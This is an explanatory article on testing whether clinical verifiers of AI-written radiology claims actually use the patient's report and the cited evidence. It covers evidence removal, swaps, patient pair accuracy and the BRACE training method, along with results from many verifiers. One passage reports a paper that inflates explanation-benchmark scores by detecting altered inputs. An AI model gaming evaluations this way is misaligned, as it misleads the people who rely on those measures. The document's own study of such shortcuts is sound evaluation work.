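# Testing whether a clinical verifier uses its evidence, by removing and swapping it

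## What a clinical verifier does, and what removing or swapping its evidence can show

A clinical verifier is a machine learning model that accepts or rejects a claim about a patient, given material about the patient and evidence for the claim. Language models now draft radiology reports and answer clinical questions with citations, and their mistakes read as fluently as their correct sentences. A verifier is meant to catch those mistakes before a clinician relies on them.

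The usual way to evaluate a verifier is to collect examples with known labels and count how many it gets right. But a model can get them right for the wrong reasons. If most claims with the word "no" in them happen to be false in the test data, a model can learn to reject claims with that word without using the evidence. Researchers call this kind of pattern a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the test data without the reasoning the task's designers intended. To check for shortcuts, evaluators take a trained verifier, remove or replace its evidence, and see whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, the evidence played no part in the decision, but a change is harder to interpret than it first appears.

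### One claim, one sentence, two patients

A verifier takes a case, a claim and evidence as inputs. The case is the material about the patient. In studies that use the text of chest radiograph (ordinary X-ray) reports, the case is the findings section, where the radiologist describes the image. The claim is the statement to check. The evidence is the material that should support the claim, which may be reference text, the image itself or the abstract of a clinical trial, depending on the study. Most claims in the radiograph studies are about whether a finding, such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), is present or absent.

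A verifier might be given the claim "cardiomegaly is absent", meaning that the heart is not enlarged. The evidence is a sentence from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, that includes the words "there is no associated cardiomegaly". One patient has a normal heart and another has an enlarged heart, and the radiologist's report describes each correctly. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues, 2026) uses these two patients to introduce its tests. The verifier should accept the claim for the first patient and reject it for the second, although the claim and the evidence are identical for both.

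The verifier should therefore accept a claim only if the case agrees with it and the evidence supports it. An example that meets both conditions is a supported example. This is a rather weak notion of support, because the Radiopaedia sentence is general knowledge about a disease, and only the report can establish that this particular heart is normal. A sceptical radiologist might hesitate to call the sentence evidence at all. Still, the rule is clear enough for labelling examples, and it captures part of what people reasonably expect of a citation, which is that it is relevant to the sentence it follows and agrees with it.

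Rejection means that the citation does not support the claim, which may still be true. For example, "cardiomegaly is absent" is true of the patient with the normal heart, but a citation about rib fractures does not support it.

### Ways to alter the evidence

In evidence removal, the evaluator runs the verifier with the evidence field empty and everything else unchanged. In a random swap, the evaluator shuffles the evidence so that each example gets another example's evidence but keeps its own case and claim. A swap is harder to pass by accident because the verifier still receives fluent medical prose, so a rule like "reject whenever the field is empty" no longer helps.

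But a random swap is an imprecise test. Most of the shuffled text concerns a different finding from the claim, so a verifier can pass by checking only whether the evidence and the claim share a word such as "cardiomegaly". Some of the shuffled text also supports the claim by chance. With seven findings, two states each and an even spread of supporting sentences, about one swap in fourteen gives an example another sentence that supports its claim, and the verifier should still accept it.

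A verifier can't reliably reject unsupporting evidence on the same topic by matching words. For example, the evaluator might supply "cardiomegaly is enlargement of the heart", which supports neither the presence nor the absence of the finding. Wrong-state evidence is a stricter test. The evaluator leaves the claim as "cardiomegaly is absent" but supplies text for the opposite state, such as "the radiograph typically shows cardiomegaly". This text is on topic and supports one of the two states, so the verifier must recognize which one in order to reject it. In radiology, that often depends on a single "no".

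A change of source should not alter the verifier's decision. The evaluator replaces the evidence sentence with another of the same meaning, such as "heart size is usually normal", ideally from an article outside the training data. This check can expose a model that has memorised a few dozen training sentences, accepts those and rejects everything else. Such a model looks perfectly sensitive to evidence under destructive changes, because it rejects every altered sentence. Only a change that preserves the meaning reveals the problem, because the model wrongly rejects the unfamiliar sentence.

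The table gives the correct decision on "cardiomegaly is absent" under each condition. The last two columns show the decisions of two deliberately incomplete verifiers. One receives no case and the other receives no evidence, but each makes perfect use of what it does receive.

| Condition | Evidence | Patient's heart | Correct verifier | Verifier without the case | Verifier without the evidence |
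|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right evidence | "There is no associated cardiomegaly" | normal | accept | accept | accept |
| Evidence removal | none | normal | reject | reject | accept |
| Random swap | a sentence about rib fractures | normal | reject | reject | accept |
| Unsupporting, same topic | "Cardiomegaly is enlargement of the heart" | normal | reject | reject | accept |
| Wrong-state evidence | "The radiograph typically shows cardiomegaly" | normal | reject | reject | accept |
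| Change of source | "Heart size is usually normal" | normal | accept | accept | accept |
| Contradicted example | "There is no associated cardiomegaly" | enlarged | reject | accept | reject |

The verifier without the case agrees with the correct verifier in every row except the last. It has no information about the patient, yet it passes every test that alters only the evidence. An evaluator can't find out whether the case affects a verifier's output with any test that holds the case fixed, and has to change the patient instead.

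Wrong-state evidence and a contradicted example are easy to confuse because in both, the evidence conflicts with the patient's report. They differ in which of the two the claim agrees with. With wrong-state evidence, the claim agrees with the patient's report, and the citation is at fault. In a contradicted example, the claim agrees with the citation and is wrong about the patient. A verifier that isn't given the case can still reject wrong-state evidence, but it accepts the contradicted example. A verifier that isn't given the evidence can reject the contradicted example, but it accepts wrong-state evidence. A good result on one test is therefore no reason to expect a good result on the other. Accepting the contradicted example is more dangerous for the patient, because it puts a false statement into the record with a respectable citation behind it.

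### The measures, on five examples

A verifier usually gives each example a score between 0 and 1 and accepts the claim if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose five examples all carry the claim "cardiomegaly is absent", and the verifier without the case scores them as follows.

| Example | Patient's heart | Evidence | Supported? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | supports the claim | yes | 0.9 |
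| 2 | normal | supports the claim, other wording | yes | 0.8 |
| 3 | enlarged | same sentence as example 1 | no, contradicted | 0.9 |
| 4 | normal | definition of cardiomegaly | no | 0.3 |
| 5 | normal | rib fractures | no | 0.1 |

The most common summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen supported example scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Two supported examples (1 and 2) and three unsupported examples (3, 4 and 5) make six pairs. Example 1 ties with example 3 and scores higher than examples 4 and 5, which contributes 2.5. Example 2 scores lower than example 3 and higher than examples 4 and 5, which contributes 2. The AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

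That is a decent number for a model with no information about the patient, and it can rise without any improvement in the model. With seven more examples that have irrelevant evidence and low scores, the supported examples win 18.5 of 20 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.925. The AUROC depends heavily on the mix of unsupported examples, and irrelevant citations are by far the easiest kind to generate in bulk.

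If we remove the evidence, the verifier has only the claim, which is the same in all five examples, so every pair ties and the AUROC drops from 0.925 to 0.5. This large drop proves that the evidence affects the score, but it doesn't show whether the patient does, so it isn't enough to establish that the verifier is doing its job.

An unchanged AUROC after removal is also ambiguous, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If removal lowers every score by 0.4, the order and the AUROC stay the same, even though the verifier may now correctly reject every claim. A good verifier might also still rank the patient with the normal heart above the patient with the enlarged heart without the evidence, because the report still supports the claim for the first patient and not for the second.

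The accepted share is the fraction of a group of examples that the verifier accepts at a fixed threshold, so it measures decisions instead of rankings. Evaluators commonly set the threshold so that the verifier accepts 90% of the supported examples, which makes models with different score scales comparable, and then compute the share separately for each kind of unsupported example. At a threshold of 0.5, the verifier in the table accepts both supported examples, neither of the examples with unsupporting evidence, and the one contradicted example. The concern is the accepted contradicted example, which a single AUROC over the whole set hides. If the question is whether altering the evidence changes decisions, the threshold should stay the same before and after the alteration, because fitting a new one for each condition may hide part of the drop that the test is meant to detect.

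Examples 1 and 3 have the same claim and evidence sentence but different cases, so comparing their scores tests more directly whether the verifier uses the patient's case. Patient pair accuracy is the share of such pairs in which the supported example scores higher than the contradicted one, with ties again counted as half. A verifier that doesn't see the case gives both examples the same score, so its patient pair accuracy is exactly 0.5, however high its AUROC is.

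For models that return only a yes or a no, the natural measure is the share of examples whose answer changes after the alteration. A higher share isn't always better. On the five examples, a correct verifier accepts two claims and should reject both when the evidence is removed, so the ideal share is 40%. The verifier without the case accepts three claims and rejects all three when the evidence is removed. Its share is 60% because it changes its answer on a claim it should never have accepted. If a model samples its answers at random, some answers will change on a rerun with nothing altered, so the evaluator needs that rerun rate for comparison.

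Finally, the intervention gap is the score with the right evidence minus the score with the altered evidence. If f(c, e, y) is the score for case c, evidence e and claim y, and e′ is the altered evidence, then

gap = f(c, e, y) − f(c, e′, y).

If the score for the patient with the normal heart falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when the evidence is removed, the gap is 0.8. On supported examples, the gap should be clearly positive under removal, a swap, unsupporting evidence or wrong-state evidence, and close to zero under a change of source. The gap also shows changes too small to alter a decision. For example, a fall from 0.95 to 0.60 is a gap of 0.35, but the answer stays the same at a threshold of 0.5. The measure is restricted to supported examples because a correct verifier can have a gap near zero on the others. It gives the patient with the enlarged heart a low score with or without the citation.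 The verifier without the case has a gap of 0.8 for both patients, so averaging over all patients would make it look better than the correct verifier.

### Where these tests come from

Withholding part of the input is an older idea than clinical verifiers. It comes mostly from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone, for ten datasets. Without the premise, a classifier should do no better than always guessing the most frequent label, but on six of the ten datasets it did significantly better. The most striking gap was on SNLI, a large collection in which crowd workers wrote hypotheses to go with photo captions. The classifier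 was correct 69% of the time there, compared with 34% for always guessing the most frequent label.

Labels can be guessable without the evidence for several reasons. In SNLI, the word "Nobody" occurred 52 times and always marked a contradiction, and "sleeping" marked one 88% of the time. The captions mostly described people doing things, and Poliak and colleagues suspect that workers who needed a false sentence wrote that the people were sleeping because it was quick. In another dataset, bad grammar revealed the label. In a third, the classifier could use background knowledge, such as that experts are sentient and a campaign is not, which is hardly a defect in the data. Clinical claims can also be guessable without such a defect, since some findings are rare and a claim that one of them is present is usually wrong.

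A model of this sort is a partial-input baseline, a new model trained on only part of the input to measure how well that part alone predicts the label. Evidence removal instead tests how an already trained verifier behaves without its evidence, with no retraining. A strong baseline shows that a shortcut exists, but it takes further work to show that a given verifier relies on it. Such models are still used, for example the hypothesis-only model in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

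Fact-checking, which is closer to clinical verification, had the same problem. The FEVER dataset pairs claims with Wikipedia evidence that supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained the language model BERT on the claims without the evidence. Its accuracy was 61.7%, against 33.3% for guessing and within about 8 points of a leading system that had the evidence. Negation was the main cue. Claims containing "did not" were labelled "refutes" 83% of the time, and those containing "yet to" 90% of the time, because annotators tended to negate true claims when they had to make them false. Background knowledge explains little of this accuracy, since a simpler claim-only model scored 57.3% with pretrained word representations and 54.1% with random ones.

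Models trained on FEVER can still use evidence. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), the language model RoBERTa scored 61.5% from claims alone and 88.9% with the evidence added. Because a model can use both the shortcut and the evidence, Schuster and colleagues wanted a test set where the shortcut fails. They took 239 pairs of a claim and its evidence, and for each wrote a second pair with the same label but a contrary fact. Matching each claim with each piece of evidence gives four combinations per set, 956 in all. Every claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so the claim alone doesn't help predict the label. Three systems that had scored between 81% and 86% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims scored between 56% and 59% on the new pairs, where random guessing would score about 50%.

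This is the same as wrong-state evidence, in which the claim stays fixed and the evidence is reversed. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes a later dataset, VitaminC, that applies the idea using passages with nearly identical wording, one supporting a claim and the other contradicting it. But a clinical verifier has three inputs (the claim, the case and the evidence), while FEVER has only the claim and the evidence, so a claim-only baseline is not enough for a clinical verifier. The evaluator also needs a baseline with the claim and the case, and another with the claim and the evidence. Reversing the evidence does not test whether the verifier uses the case.

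The intervention gap has its closest ancestor in work on explanations. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that justify each label, FEVER and a set of clinical trial articles among them. They wanted to know whether the passages a model offers as its reasons, its rationale, had really influenced the prediction, and they proposed two scores. Let m(x) be the model's probability for its predicted label on the full input x, and let r be the rationale. Then

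comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

If a model's prediction depends on the rationale, deleting the rationale should lower the model's confidence a lot (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only the rationale should lower it very little (low sufficiency). A good rationale therefore has both properties. Comprehensiveness is the intervention gap under removal, except that the text removed is the rationale the model gave, while for a clinical verifier the evaluator removes the whole evidence field.

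DeYoung and colleagues found that a rationale can look right to a person but have little effect on the prediction. On the clinical trial articles, attention weights (the model's internal weighting of words) matched the human markings far better than a gradient-based method did (area under the precision-recall curve of 0.506 against 0.016). Yet deleting the passages with the highest attention left the model's confidence essentially unchanged (comprehensiveness of −0.002). The model performed poorly on this task, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the same mismatch appeared on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. This finding applies fairly directly to a verifier, because quoting the correct line of a citation doesn't show that the line affected the model's decision.

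The scores are also easy to inflate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) does this by adding a component that detects whether the model has received a whole input or one with parts removed, and adjusts the output accordingly. On the clinical trial articles, the paper reports that the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales rose from 0.13 to 0.61, while the model's F1 score on the task itself stayed at 58.2. The same problem can arise unintentionally. An empty evidence field is about the easiest alteration to detect, and a verifier that has merely learned to give empty fields a low score will show a large gap under removal, however badly it handles real text. Swapped and wrong-state passages lack this obvious sign of alteration because they are complete, ordinary sentences.

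## The revised Aachen study: verifiers that pass both tests without reading the patient's report

In April 2026, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University described a radiology verifier whose AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.556 when they swapped its evidence at random. They took this as a sign that the verifier depended on the evidence. In a later version of the paper, they no longer think such a fall is enough to show this. Neither removing the evidence nor swapping it at random changes the patient's report, so a verifier can pass both tests without using the report.

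The group showed that this happens in practice by training six verifiers on data in which the evidence and the claim were enough to predict every label. All six passed both tests. Four of them accepted, on average, 83% of a set of false AI-written statements about patients, each paired with a citation that supported it. The later version also presents BRACE (Building Report And Citation Examples), a way of building training data in which the report matters, and two measures of whether a verifier uses the report.

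### Passing both tests without the report

Take one patient with a normal heart, and build four examples from the report.

| Example | Claim | Evidence | Label | Score without the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | cardiomegaly is absent | supports "absent" | 1 | 1 |
| Contradicted | cardiomegaly is present | supports "present" | 0 | 1 |
| Unsupporting evidence | cardiomegaly is present | supports neither state | 0 | 0 |
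| Unsupporting evidence | cardiomegaly is absent | supports neither state | 0 | 0 |

The last column belongs to a verifier that receives only the evidence and the claim. It gives a score of 1 if the evidence supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The supported example ties with the contradicted one and beats the other two, so

AUROC = (0.5 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.833.

If the evaluator removes the evidence, this verifier finds no support for any claim, so all four scores become 0 and the AUROC drops to 0.5. In a large test set made up of such groups of four, randomly swapping the evidence also lowers the AUROC to nearly 0.5. Each example keeps its label but gets evidence unrelated to that label, so supported and unsupported examples are equally unlikely to score high.

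Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues pass a verifier if its AUROC is lower with swapped evidence and with removed evidence than with the original evidence. A fall from 0.833 to 0.5 easily meets that criterion. It is also roughly what an evaluator hopes to see, with good performance on the right evidence and chance performance without it.

The 0.833 is close to a real model's score. The April verifier's AUROC was 0.826 when the group ran it without the report on a test set with the same kinds of examples.

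### Two measures that keep the evidence and the claim fixed

The first remedy is patient pair accuracy. With zᵢ for the score of example i, and Π for the set of patient pairs (a supported example i and a contradicted example j with the same evidence and claim), the formula is

patient pair accuracy = (1 / |Π|) × Σ over Π of [1 if zᵢ > zⱼ, ½ if zᵢ = zⱼ, 0 if zᵢ < zⱼ].

A verifier that ignores the report scores both examples in every pair equally, so it gets exactly 0.5, however imbalanced the data are. The four examples above contain no patient pair because they all come from one patient. For a second patient, who has an enlarged heart, "cardiomegaly is absent" is contradicted and "cardiomegaly is present" is supported, so the two patients together give eight examples and two pairs.

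The second remedy is the AUROC attainable without the report, which is the best AUROC that any function of the evidence and the claim could reach on a given set. To compute it, the evaluator groups the examples by their combination of evidence e and claim y and gives every example in a group the same score, namely the share of that group that is supported:

p(i) = supported examples with the same (e, y) as i / all examples with the same (e, y) as i

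attainable AUROC = AUROC of the scores p(i).

Without the report, no verifier can do better than ranking groups by their share of supported examples. If group A has a₁ supported and a₀ unsupported examples, and group B has b₁ and b₀, then ranking A above B orders a₁b₀ pairs correctly, and ranking B above A orders b₁a₀ pairs correctly. The first product is larger exactly when A has the larger share of supported examples, so ranking all groups by that share makes the best choice for every two groups at once. Within a group, a verifier without the report must give every example the same score, so each pair is tied and counts as half, whatever that score is.

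For the two patients with one supporting sentence per state, the attainable AUROC is again 0.833, but it rises quickly when one state is more common than the other. Suppose nine of ten patients have an enlarged heart. The claim "cardiomegaly is present" with its supporting sentence is then right for nine patients, and "cardiomegaly is absent" with its sentence is right for only one. Each patient also adds two examples with unsupporting evidence, which makes 10 supported and 30 unsupported examples, or 300 pairs. A verifier that scores the "present" examples 0.9, the "absent" examples 0.1 and those with unsupporting evidence 0 ranks 290 pairs correctly, counting ties as half, for an AUROC of 0.967. It could learn the 0.9 and 0.1 from how common enlarged hearts are in the data.

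The attainable AUROC can also approach 1 when combinations of evidence and claim rarely repeat, which limits the measure's usefulness. In the single-patient example, each combination occurs only once, so the "share supported" in each group is the label of its one example. The attainable AUROC is therefore 1, although the verifier in the table scored only 0.833. The formula uses the labels of the same examples it scores, so with few repeats it effectively predicts each label from itself.

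A verifier whose AUROC exceeds the attainable AUROC on the same examples must be using the report, but one that falls short may or may not be using it. The attainable AUROC on BRACE's own training set is 0.995, because the set has many different supporting sentences and few exact repeats, yet the verifiers that learned from it do use the report. Before training, the attainable AUROC is useful mainly for spotting a set where it is exactly 1, which means that the set has no patient pairs and none of its labels requires the report.

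Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) found the same asymmetry earlier, in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI, the photo-caption dataset. It was right 70% of the time from the hypothesis alone and 91% with the premise added. They then chose examples that a simple model could solve with its shortcuts and edited only the premise to change the correct label. On the 600 edited examples, the model with the full input got between 75% and 90% right for most kinds of label change, but only 42% when a neutral pair had become an entailment. Despite the shortcuts in the data, the model had mostly learned to use the premise.

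Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They replaced one part of the input with the same part of another example and counted how often the prediction changed. They used two-part inputs and left inputs with more parts to future work. With three parts, the evaluator has to decide which one to replace, and the usual tests of clinical verifiers replace the evidence. Patient pairs instead replace the case with one that has the opposite finding state, so the correct answer has to change.

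### How BRACE builds its examples

BRACE starts from ordinary radiology reports and a reference text. The training reports come from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The findings section of each report becomes the case. An automatic labeller called CheXbert uses the impression, the section with the radiologist's conclusion, to mark each of seven findings as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. BRACE drops the uncertain findings and counts those not mentioned as absent.

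The verifier never receives the impression, so it has to infer the radiologist's conclusion from the description. The group made this harder by choosing reports in which, according to a keyword search, the impression states at least one finding that the findings section doesn't mention. Perfect patient pair accuracy may therefore be impossible, since some descriptions may not contain enough information to determine that conclusion.

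To build the evidence, two large language models judged whether sentences from Radiopaedia pointed towards the presence of a finding, its absence, or neither. Both judges assigned the same state to only 94 of 1,646 combinations of a sentence and a finding, so a third language model wrote more sentences in the style of the reference text, and the same two judges vetted them. Training used 446 supporting sentences written by the third model.

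The label of an example is the product of two factors,

label(c, e, y) = λ(c, y) × σ(e, y),

where λ is 1 if the finding state in the report matches the claim, and σ is 1 if at least one evidence sentence supports the claimed state. Both factors equal 1 in a supported example. In a contradicted example σ is 1 and λ is 0, and with unsupporting evidence σ is 0. For every finding in every report, BRACE builds one supported example, one contradicted example and two with unsupporting evidence. In about 30% of the supported and contradicted examples, it puts an unsupporting sentence about the same finding next to a supporting one, so that the verifier can't assume that every sentence it receives is useful.

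The group also built simpler training sets for comparison. One uses only the first four suitable Radiopaedia sentences for each finding state. Four others, which matter most here, contain no contradicted examples. One of these is BRACE with those examples removed, and the other three are variants of the four-sentence set with different kinds of unsupporting evidence. Without contradicted examples, λ is 1 wherever σ is 1, so the label equals σ. The attainable AUROC is 1.000 on each of these four sets, and a model can learn every label without the report.

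### Forty-three verifiers on five test sets

The group trained 30 verifiers on these sets, 11 of them on the full BRACE set, and compared them with 13 others. The 13 are seven public verifiers, five large language models with no further training, and a word-count baseline that receives no report. Besides MIMIC-CXR, they used three test sets from other hospitals in the United States and one from Spain.

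The word-count baseline is deliberately crude. It counts words and two-word phrases in the claim and the evidence, gives rarer ones more weight, and feeds the result into a logistic regression. Its AUROC on MIMIC-CXR is 0.966, higher than that of any of the five language models, the largest of which has 284 billion parameters. Its patient pair accuracy is necessarily 0.500.

Much of that 0.966 probably comes from how common the findings are. In the MIMIC-CXR test set, 952 of the 1,201 finding states are "present", including 257 of 289 for cardiomegaly, which is close to the nine in ten of the worked example. Elazar and colleagues warn that a model's behaviour is hard to interpret when it receives only part of the input it was trained on, because the unfamiliar format alone may affect it. The April verifier was tested this way when it scored 0.826 without the report. A model trained from the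 start without the report scored far higher, though on a different test set, so the April figure may understate how well a model can predict the answer from the evidence and the claim alone.

| Verifiers | Patient pair accuracy on MIMIC-CXR | Accepted share of contradicted AI-written statements |
|---|---|---|
| 11 trained with BRACE | 0.897 to 0.927 | 0.239 on average |
| 6 trained without contradicted examples | 0.496 to 0.587 | 0.830 on average for four of them |
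| Word-count baseline | 0.500 | 0.653 |
| 5 language models without further training | 0.883 to 0.925 | below 0.653 for each |

The six verifiers trained without contradicted examples received the report during both training and testing but barely used it. Their patient pair accuracy ranged from 0.452 to 0.639 on the other four test sets. On every set, all six scored below every BRACE-trained verifier.

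The cleanest comparison uses a single model, Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about 8 billion parameters. The group fine-tuned it with the same procedure on data with and without contradicted examples. Patient pair accuracy on MIMIC-CXR was 0.927 with those examples and 0.502 without them. Only the training examples changed, so the model's size and design can't explain the difference.

The BRACE-trained verifiers still used the report at other hospitals, but less consistently. Their patient pair accuracy on the other four sets ranged from 0.672 to 0.976 and was lowest on PadChest-GR, the Spanish set. Its reports are English translations of separate sentences, and its labels come from radiologists instead of CheXbert. The group can't tell which of these two differences explains the lower accuracy.

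To check the automatic report labels behind these numbers, two board-certified radiologists read a sample of reports. They agreed with the labels in 96.4% and 95.7% of cases, and with each other in 97.7%. On Open-I, one of the American sets, the group also replaced the CheXbert labels with topics that human coders had assigned. The two kinds of label disagreed quite often for some findings, but the ranking of the verifiers hardly changed (a correlation of 0.981).

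The evidence labels did worse. Both radiologists confirmed 75.3% of a sample of the written sentences as supporting their assigned state, but only 18.9% of the Radiopaedia sentences that the judges had picked for the four-sentence sets. The group then repeated the evaluation using only the support that both radiologists had confirmed, which covers 5 of the 14 finding states. The BRACE-trained verifiers still had higher patient pair accuracy than all those trained without contradicted examples, except on PadChest-GR. The finding about the report thus seems fairly robust to doubts about the evidence, though on a much narrower set of claims.

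### False statements with good citations

Patient pairs are artificial, so the group also tested the verifiers on statements written by AI. Their main source was *ReXErr* (2024), a method developed with radiologists for adding realistic errors to radiology reports. They took unchanged sentences and sentences in which a language model had invented a finding or denied a real one. To limit labelling mistakes, they kept a statement only if its ReXErr label agreed with the CheXbert label of the impression. They rewrote each statement as a plain claim, such as "pleural effusion is present", and attached a supporting citation. This left 1,563 statements that agreed with the patient's report and 472 that contradicted it.

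Each verifier used the threshold at which it accepted 90% of the supported MIMIC-CXR examples. At that threshold, the BRACE-trained verifiers accepted 23.9% of the contradicted statements on average, and the verifiers trained without contradicted examples accepted 83.0%. The 83.0% average covers four of the six verifiers because the other two gave so many examples the same score that they couldn't be set to accept close to 90%. A verifier that ignores the report can't distinguish a false statement from a true one with the same claim and citation, so if it accepts about 90% of the true ones, it should accept something like 83% of the false ones.

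The word-count baseline did better than those four, at 65.3%, without using any report. Its training set did include contradicted examples, so it could learn which claims are usually false in this hospital's data, such as "cardiomegaly is absent". That lowers the accepted share but does not protect a patient who is an exception.

An accepted share of 23.9% is still high for a safety check, since about one in four false statements with a good citation would get through. The share depends on the kind of contradiction. On the constructed test examples, the BRACE-trained verifiers were best at rejecting a claim that a finding is absent when the impression states it, which would be a missed finding in practice. They were worse when the impression explicitly ruled out a finding that the claim called present, and worst when the impression didn't mention the finding. In that last group, the contradiction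 depends on the convention that unmentioned findings are absent, and a radiologist might also dispute some of the labels.

*CorBenchX* (2025), which presents a rival dataset of report errors, criticises ReXErr for unrealistically putting exactly three errors into every report and for leaving out confusions of left and right. The first objection matters little here, because the verifiers score each statement separately. The second is more serious, and it also applies to BRACE, whose claims concern only whether one of seven findings is present or absent. The results therefore don't cover errors about the side, size or change of a finding.

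To test whether patient pair accuracy predicts which verifiers will accept false statements, the group ranked all 43 verifiers by patient pair accuracy, by AUROC and by the share of contradicted statements they accepted, and computed the rank correlations. A correlation of −1 would mean that the measure orders the verifiers perfectly, with the highest-scoring one accepting the fewest false statements.

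| Contradicted statements | Correlation with patient pair accuracy | Correlation with AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ReXErr, rewritten as plain claims | −0.829 | −0.699 |
| ReXErr, original wording | −0.429 | −0.146 |
| Six AI report generators, rewritten as plain claims | −0.774 | −0.726 |
| Six AI report generators, original wording | −0.414 | −0.210 |

Patient pair accuracy is the better predictor in every row and in all 96 variants of the analysis that used this kind of citation. But its advantage over AUROC is modest for the plain claims, and both correlations are much weaker with the original wording. This is a limitation because a deployed verifier would receive sentences as a model writes them. The correlations probably weaken because the trained verifiers were trained on claims in one fixed form, while a real sentence may also mention size, location or a second problem.

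The 43 verifiers aren't independent observations either, because many share an architecture or a training set. A cluster of good verifiers and a cluster of bad ones can produce a strong correlation even if the measure is a poor guide to the order within each cluster. Patient pair accuracy also loses its advantage over AUROC when the citation may be at fault. With citations from a search engine, the correlation was −0.173 for patient pair accuracy and −0.686 for AUROC, which makes sense because patient pairs vary only the report.

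The group also checked the verifiers on whole reports, comparing the share of statements a verifier rejected in each AI-written report with the number of clinically significant errors radiologists had counted in it. Four of the 11 BRACE-trained verifiers showed a clear association on one dataset (Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, of 0.415 to 0.574), but none did on the other. The samples were small, with 33 and 68 usable reports, and the radiologists had counted many errors that can't be expressed as the presence or absence of one of seven findings.

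### Using the right part of the report

A patient pair accuracy above 0.5 shows that the report affects the scores, but the effect may come from the wrong part of the report. Reports on patients with pleural effusions might tend to be longer or mention drainage tubes more often. A verifier could then rank many pairs correctly from length or the word "tube", without using the description of the fluid.

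Partial-input baselines can miss a shortcut like this. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with an artificial version of SNLI. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, chosen so that only the combination revealed the label. For example, A with B meant entailment, A with F contradiction, and A with D neutral. Neither code word predicts the label by itself, so a baseline given only the premise or only the hypothesis can't exploit the pattern. A model given both can score perfectly without using the meaning of either sentence.

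The problem also occurs in real data. A model given only the SNLI hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. When Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, so that one word solved 15% of the examples that had looked too hard for shortcuts. In one example, the model saw the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the word "camera", and correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children near cameras in the training data are usually smiling. A clinical verifier could use a similar shortcut by combining the claim "pleural effusion is present" with the word "tube" in a report, and a baseline without the report would never reveal it.

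Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues ran a control that addresses part of this worry. They replaced each patient's findings section with that of another patient whose impression had the same finding state and CheXbert class. The correct decision stays the same, so a verifier that relies on the finding should rarely change its answer, while one that relies on incidental details of the report should change it more often. Across MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus, the test set from Stanford, the BRACE-trained verifiers changed 5.0% to 10.4% of their decisions, while the five language models changed 19.0% to 27.8%.

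The BRACE-trained verifiers' low figure is a good result only because their patient pair accuracy is also high, since a verifier that ignores the report would change no decisions here. More than half of the MIMIC-CXR examples also carry evidence that doesn't support the claim. A verifier that rejects these because of the evidence will keep rejecting them whatever the report contains. The language models often accept them if the report agrees with the claim, which gives them more decisions to change, so some of the gap probably reflects their weaker use of citations. The control also can't catch a shortcut that most reports with the same finding share. If nearly all patients with effusions had tubes, for example, the replacement report would mention one too.

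### Recipes in place of radiology reports

To see whether the method works outside radiology, the group applied it to food allergens. A recipe's directions replaced the patient's report, and the claims, such as "egg is present", covered six allergens. The group labeled the claims using the ingredient list, which the verifier didn't receive, and removed every case in which the directions named the allergen. The verifier therefore had to infer whether a batter contains egg, for example, from how the cook handles it. The evidence came from Wikipedia articles about allergies and foods. For each allergen, the group kept equal numbers of recipes with and without it.

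The food verifier ranked 79.2% of recipe pairs (the equivalent of patient pairs) correctly, so it used the recipe, though less successfully than the radiology verifiers used the report. Its AUROC was 0.934, below the 0.968 attainable without the recipe, so comparing AUROCs alone would not have shown that the recipe mattered.

That 0.968 also shows how much the attainable value depends on hindsight. The two states are balanced, so a baseline cannot rely on one being more common. The word-count baseline for food reached an AUROC of 0.838 on the validation recipes, almost exactly the 0.833 of the four-example calculation. Most of the gap between 0.838 and 0.968 presumably comes from combinations of evidence and claim that are too rare for their labels to be predicted in advance.

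At the threshold that accepted 90% of the supported food examples, the food verifier accepted 49.3% of the contradicted ones. The word-count baseline, which never received a recipe, accepted 89.8%. Both passed the evidence-removal and random-swap tests.

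## Claims with citations: models that check the report and skip the cited text

A claim can be right about the patient and still have a bad citation, as when "cardiomegaly is absent" is true but cites a sentence about rib fractures. A verifier that relies on the report alone will accept it. This adds nothing untrue to the record, but it makes the citations unreliable. Clinicians then have to open every source or risk being reassured by text that has nothing to do with the claim.

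Citations often don't fully support the claims they are attached to. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, put 222 questions about cardiovascular risk and diabetes to 14 language models. The models had to answer from four clinical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quote to every clinical claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them, as judged by another language model. For GPT-5.4, the share of claims fully supported was 75.6%. In most of the cases that fell short, the quote covered only some points of the claim. Searching the same guideline sections for better quotes raised Claude Opus 5's share to 85.1%, which shows that better quotes usually existed.

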